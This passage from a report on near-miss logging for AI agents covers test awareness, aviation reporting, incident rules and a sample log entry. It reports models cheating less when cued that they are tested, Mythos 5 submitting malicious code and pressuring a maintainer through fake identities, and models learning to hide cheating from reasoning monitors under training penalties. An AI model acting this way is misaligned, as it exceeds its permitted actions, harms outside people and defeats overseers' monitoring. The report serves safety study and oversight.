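Comparing near-miss rates before and after a model update is risky because the two versions may respond differently to signs that they are being tested. In a task with a planted chance to cheat, peralice added an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Without the line, the new version cheated 23 percentage points less often than the old one. With it, the gap was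 46 points, so half of that apparent improvement depended on the added line.

The record's accuracy can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, a better ability to evade monitoring of the written reasoning. If a near-miss record based on that reasoning flagged fewer cases for the newer model, the agent might be safer, it might have recognised the test, or the record might have missed more cases.

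An operator can separate some of these explanations by running both versions on the same tasks, with and without cues that suggest a test, and measuring the record's recall on each version. The cases used to measure recall have to come from each version's own runs, because a program that reads the old model's reasoning well may misread the new model's. Probes have to be retested on the new model for the same reason.

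Suppose the record catches 40 of 50 known near misses from the old version and 20 of 50 from the new one. In real use, people confirm 400 flags for the old version and 200 for the new one. Dividing each count by recall gives 500 near misses for both versions, so the lower count is not evidence of improvement. But with only 50 known cases per version, the plausible range is about 450 to 600 for the old version and 370 to 720 for the new one. The new version could still be noticeably safer or more dangerous, and the operator would need more known cases to find out which.

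## Using near-miss logs as experimental safety signals

A near-miss record with known error rates can still do harm if people draw conclusions it can't support. Aviation has collected near-miss reports for 50 years, and its experience is a useful guide to what such reports can show.

### Fifty years of reports from pilots

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly, and the plane hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

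After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in 1976, and NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports voluntarily. Analysts read each report and may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes the names, adds selected reports to a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards.

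People who file reports get limited legal protection. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within 10 days, acted unintentionally and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection is meant to encourage reports of honest mistakes. Without the limits, a pilot could break a rule on purpose and file a report to escape the penalty.

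ASRS warns that its report counts don't measure the rate of accidents or even of near misses. If reports of wrong-runway landings double in a year, pilots may be making the mistake more often, or an airline may have started encouraging them to report it. Nobody knows how many similar events went unreported, so the count is at best a lower limit on how many occurred.

Some safety programmes have nevertheless used near misses to predict accidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. In 1969, Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and arrived at a ratio of 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury. Many companies concluded that reducing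 near misses would reduce deaths in proportion.

Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, objected that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records are lost, and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) argued that people had confused the claim that near misses and accidents share causes with the claim that they occur in a fixed ratio. Their data from British railways gave some support to the claim about shared causes. That is enough to make near misses worth studying, but not to predict accidents from how many near misses occur.

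For agents, there is also a mathematical reason to doubt a fixed ratio. If pᵢ is the probability of a harmful call at decision point i, then

expected harmful calls = Σ pᵢ

Suppose an agent reaches 100 decision points with a 10 per cent chance of a deletion and 100,000 with a 0.1 per cent chance. It should make about 10 deletions at the first group and about 100 at the second. A log that records only chances of 10 per cent or more would include just the first group, so an operator who fixed every logged near miss would prevent about 9 per cent of the deletions. This percentage would differ for a different mix of tasks.

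Near misses can also reassure people. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants to assess the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another exercise, people who knew that earlier near misses had ended well were more willing to drive a Mars rover through a possible storm. The same researchers later found that people become more cautious when the description of a near miss stresses how nearly a disaster happened, and less cautious when it stresses that none did.

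An entry that reads "deletion blocked, no damage" could make an operator more confident in the agent. The operator would be more likely to fix the problem if the entry described the same event as "A rule added last week prevented the loss of the only copy of these records."

The comparison with aviation fails in some important ways. A pilot remembers the event and decides whether to report it. Most near-miss records for agents are generated by software, and an agent asked for one may invent its content. Legal protection encourages pilots to report because they fear losing their licences. It could also encourage a company's staff to report problems, but there is no evidence that promising an agent immunity would make its reports more accurate. For an agent, the closest equivalent to legal protection is its developer's choice about whether to use the reports in training.

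Aviation near misses are usually events that others can confirm, such as two planes passing too close on radar. For an agent, the closeness of a near miss may exist only as the rate at which it makes the call across reruns. However, an operator can rerun an agent 100 times from the same point, which no airline can do with a crew, and one near miss may reveal a weakness in every copy of the model.

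### Uses that can tolerate errors

Near-miss logs are most defensible when someone checks each entry before anything important depends on it. Choosing runs for human review is the clearest example. In the earlier example, only 17 per cent of flags were correct, but near misses made up just 0.5 per cent of all decisions, so a reviewer reading flagged decisions would find them over 30 times as fast as one reading decisions at random. A false alarm wastes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't change the agent or its permissions.

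Near-miss logs are also good for writing new tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity evaluation. The researchers, at AISI, turned this executed attack into 100 simulated scenarios, ran eight models on them, and found that other models attempted similar attacks. A near miss could be the starting point for a test in the same way. An error in the original log entry wouldn't matter much, because the test would produce its own evidence.

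Near misses can also reveal unclear permissions. If the disk-space agent hesitates to delete the same snapshot in 20 runs, the operator can check whether the company has said who may approve the deletion. This check is useful even if the agent's stated reason for hesitating is false. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a real case of unclear limits, in which the agents had open internet access and nobody had specifically told them not to use it for social engineering (deceiving people into helping them).

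Comparing model versions is reasonable if the tasks, starting point, guards and sampling settings stay fixed and the operator measures what share of near misses the record captures for each version. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic made a comparison of this kind. Starting from one point in the incident transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

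A fixed protocol can still fail if models respond differently to being tested. In AISI's replays, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

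### Conclusions the log can't support

A near-miss entry can't prove intent. AISI's investigators found intent hard to establish even with the full reasoning and an actual attack to examine. They resumed Mythos 5's task from a summary of its earlier work, edited to add evidence that its target was a real person unrelated to the evaluation. Even with 16 such edits, the model attacked in every sample. When the investigators separately asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

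Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, so the true rate is plausibly between about 4 and 30 per cent. They suggest that the model used motivated reasoning, accepting bad arguments that its plan was safe. For example, it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the code included an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. They present motivated reasoning as a hypothesis that their evidence supports, and a single sentence about a call the agent never made is much weaker evidence than theirs.

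Ranking models by their number of near misses is also misleading. In AISI's replays, models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. If two models differed this much in runs without an attack, one could have five times as many entries about harm just because it wrote about harm more often. Differences in guards, or in how much reasoning each provider releases, would distort the ranking further.

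A pass mark has similar problems. If a developer may release a model only when it has fewer than five near misses per 1,000 runs, the developer can meet the target by making the agent safer, but also by shortening its reasoning, asking for fewer self-reports or choosing easier tasks.

An empty log is weak evidence of safety, since logging may catch only a small share of near misses, or a smaller share than it did before an update. In the UK evaluation, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the runs, but its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Unchecked successes don't make up for this weakness, since Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relation between them and policy violations.

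### What happens when developers train against the record

Automatic punishment may be the most damaging of these uses, because it can make the record less accurate. For an agent, punishment means a lower reward during training whenever the record flags a near miss. If a proportion s of runs contain a near miss, the record's recall is r and each flag costs λ, then, ignoring false alarms,

expected penalty per run = λ × s × r

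If near misses occur in 5 per cent of runs and the log detects 80 per cent of them, the penalty averages 0.04λ per run. Training can halve this penalty by making near misses half as common or by halving the share that the log detects. The agent's reward and the logged near-miss rate would be the same in both cases.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and often wrote out its plans to do so. A second model could catch much of the cheating by reading this reasoning. When the researchers penalised these "bad thoughts", the model wrote fewer of them but still cheated on many tasks, and the monitor missed much of the cheating because the reasoning no longer mentioned it. The researchers recommended against putting strong pressure on the written reasoning.

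Later experiments showed other ways that training can hide information. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) penalised particular words in a model's reasoning, and the model learned to substitute others while solving the problem in the same way. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) penalised only the model's final output, and its reasoning still became less revealing. They suggest that a model that learns to write harmless-looking outputs may apply the same habit to its reasoning, and that training may reward harmless-looking reasoning because it tends to come before harmless-looking outputs. A developer who penalises only stopped calls could therefore still make the record based on reasoning less informative.

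Models can also be trained to evade activation probes. When Gupta and Jenner (2025) tried this with several kinds of probe, the probes that scored each token separately were easy to evade, while some that combined information from the whole text were harder.

Mythos 5 is an example of how misleading reasoning can weaken monitoring, even though nobody has shown that penalties caused that reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident. Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified.

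A developer who finds a serious near miss during training should respond to it, but can do so without penalising the agent for revealing it. They could fix the tool permissions, remove a flaw in the task that rewards cheating, or add examples of good behaviour. The developer should also keep some records and tests out of training so that an independent measure remains.

### When to act on an unproven signal

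There is a good argument for acting on serious signals before anyone has confirmed them. Suppose a flag has a 17 per cent chance of being a real near miss, and a real one means a 10 per cent chance that the agent deletes records worth $200,000 in the same situation. The expected loss is

0.17 × 0.10 × $200,000 = $3,400

If pausing the agent for an hour costs $500, the operator should pause it, even though the flag is probably wrong. If the records would cost only $200 to restore, the expected loss is $3.40, so the operator should let the agent continue.

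AISI stopped all its evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the Tor alert, long before it had finished investigating. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a proposal from March 2025, would require similarly prompt reporting. Developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment.

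The calculation supports measures that are quick and easy to reverse, such as pausing the agent, withdrawing a credential or making a backup. It doesn't justify retraining the model on the flag or blaming an engineer for it, since the effects would remain even if the flag proved to be a false alarm. If the pause becomes automatic, the operator also needs a severity threshold, because staff who see hundreds of needless pauses may start overriding them without looking.

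### Where an unexecuted call fits in incident rules

On 16 October 2026, the US technical standards agency NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It defines a control near-miss as an event that didn't become an incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

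A stopped call normally compromises nothing, so it isn't a control incident, but it could be a near-miss. The definitions are harder to apply to calls the agent never issued. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead distinguishes AI incidents, which involve actual harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The following table shows how the two sets of definitions would probably apply.

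| Event | US practices | OECD terms |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submits malicious code to a real project and the maintainer refuses it | Control incident | Hazard, if no harm follows |
| A guard blocks the snapshot deletion | Control near-miss, if the risk was foreseeable or imminent | Hazard |
| The reasoning weighs the deletion and rejects it | Probably neither without other evidence | Probably neither |
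| 14 of 100 reruns delete the snapshot | Arguably a near-miss, because the risk is now foreseeable | Arguably a hazard |
| An attacker's planted instruction leads to a deletion call, which a guard blocks | Probably neither, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed | Hazard |

Under the practices, organisations should also preserve "rejected actions and tool calls" to the extent needed to investigate an incident. A stopped call clearly fits that description. It is less clear whether an option the agent only mentioned in its reasoning does, although the practices separately call for logs that can be used to reconstruct reasoning traces. Neither practice requires an operator to rerun every agent in search of unlikely deletions.

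Reporting near-misses to the government is voluntary too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should meet any legal reporting duties and then share information about control incidents and near-misses with centres at NIST and the NSA. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety information from formal notification of a qualifying incident. Most unexecuted calls belong in ongoing information sharing.

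Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show why the distinction between executed and unexecuted actions matters. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, which implies that unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so these rates don't apply to ordinary products.

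These were executed breaches, although the attack failed. By the time the maintainer refused the malicious code, the agent had already submitted it, created fake identities and used them to pressure him. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes another failure that involved an executed call, in which Sol put a malicious server on the internet that couldn't work because it used the wrong network port.

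Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* uses the UK case to argue for near-miss reporting, because the attempts were caught before any known harm. A near-miss decision, however, requires a call that didn't run. The closest event in AISI's account is the agent considering a new identity after someone publicly challenged its code. The 10 runs were selected for actions the agents took, so the number of near-miss decisions could be below 10 or well above it.

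### What an incident report should include

Existing proposals mostly begin with something an agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. Some of this information, such as the agent's written reasoning, is available only to the developer or the company that deployed the agent. The proposal would let them attach it to a report or keep it until an investigator asks for it.

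*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that the cause may be a faulty tool, the wrong choice of tool, an incorrect argument or a bad sequence of calls. It also warns that raw logs can be hard to interpret. For example, if an agent operates a web page, its log may record only a click on a region of the screen. A stopped click would be useless in a near-miss log unless the software also saved the button's label.

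Eurasia Review proposes a short record that covers the agent's assignment and tools, the action it attempted or completed, the evidence, how people detected and contained the problem, and any effects on others. The record would separate observed behaviour from researchers' guesses about intent. Attempted actions could include stopped calls, but recording the options an agent rejected would require another field.

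The national security proposal from March 2025 defines incidents more broadly. Developers would first write a case for why their system is safe enough to release, and any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. Whether an unexecuted call counts would therefore depend on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that the agent never tries to copy its own weights, one blocked attempt would weaken that claim and count as an incident. If the developer instead claims that a guard stops every such attempt, the same event would support the claim.

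These formats may change. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents recommended recording activity in the reasoning layer and agreeing on common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to examine how logging should change for AI, which could lead to new guidance.

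The EU AI Act's logging duties are binding but less specific. High-risk systems will have to record events automatically, including those that help identify when the system may present a risk. Providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A stopped deletion could easily be relevant to such a risk, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a record of options an agent rejected. Its separate duty to report serious incidents applies to events that lead to specified harms, such as death or serious damage to property, so a near miss alone wouldn't trigger it.

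### Storage, privacy and access

The text of a 10,000-token run takes up about 40 kilobytes, and 100 reruns of that length take up about 4 megabytes, although the computing time for the reruns costs far more than the storage. Activations take up much more space. A large model might have 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, saving every layer for 10,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes, while saving one layer at one decision point takes 16 kilobytes. An operator who wants to use probes should usually save activations at a few chosen points, or save just enough information to recompute them later.

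Logs with short retention periods can be deleted before anyone knows to check them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A log kept for only 30 days would have been gone by then.

Keeping everything for years also creates privacy problems. The disk-space agent's reasoning might include a customer's name, a password from a configuration file or a guess about why the snapshot's owner is off work. The call it rejected may contain the same private data as a call it makes. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence preservation with privacy and data-minimisation duties before an incident occurs. Companies could keep the structured entry for longer than the full transcript,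 and preserve the transcript only when a reviewer confirms that it matters.

Investigators can also have different levels of access. For the Mythos 5 investigation, AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers read the unredacted transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions. The agent should have no access to the near-miss log, because it could edit the log to remove evidence or read it to learn what kinds of wording get flagged. Developers should also keep the log out of future training data so that models don't learn this from it.

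### A sample entry

This entry for the disk-space agent uses the invented reasoning and rerun results from earlier in the report. It separates what happened from what someone inferred and gives rerun rates from two starting points. The operator counts a case as a near miss if at least 10 per cent of reruns from a stated point delete the snapshot.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Model version 4.2; system prompt version 17; normal sampling settings |
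| Test status | Real task on a company server. The reasoning doesn't mention a test, but the agent may still have suspected one. |
| Unexecuted call | Deletion tool, with the snapshot's identifier. The agent never issued it, so no guard was involved. |
| Next executed call | List large files |
| Permission at the time | No approval on file; only remaining copy of some customer records |
| Source | Full written reasoning: "deleting it would fix the problem in one step". A judge model extracted the action and one person confirmed it. |
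| Stated reason for rejection | "nobody has approved deleting it". Nobody has tested whether this reason drove the decision. |
| Reruns from before the reasoning | 3 of 100 delete the snapshot next (95% interval: 1 to 8.5%) |
| Reruns from just after the quoted source sentence | 14 of 100 delete the snapshot next (95% interval: 8.5 to 22%) |
| Known error rate | The extraction program found 40 of 50 known cases for this model version (95% interval for recall: 67 to 89%) |
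| Other uncertainty | The reruns used a simulated approval service. They counted only the next call, so they would miss a later deletion. |
| Classification | Possible near miss. The second interval includes the operator's 10% threshold. |
| Permitted uses | Human review, new tests and clarifying who can approve deletions. Not for training penalties or release decisions. |
| Access and retention | Safety team only; delete the full transcript after six months unless an investigation needs it |
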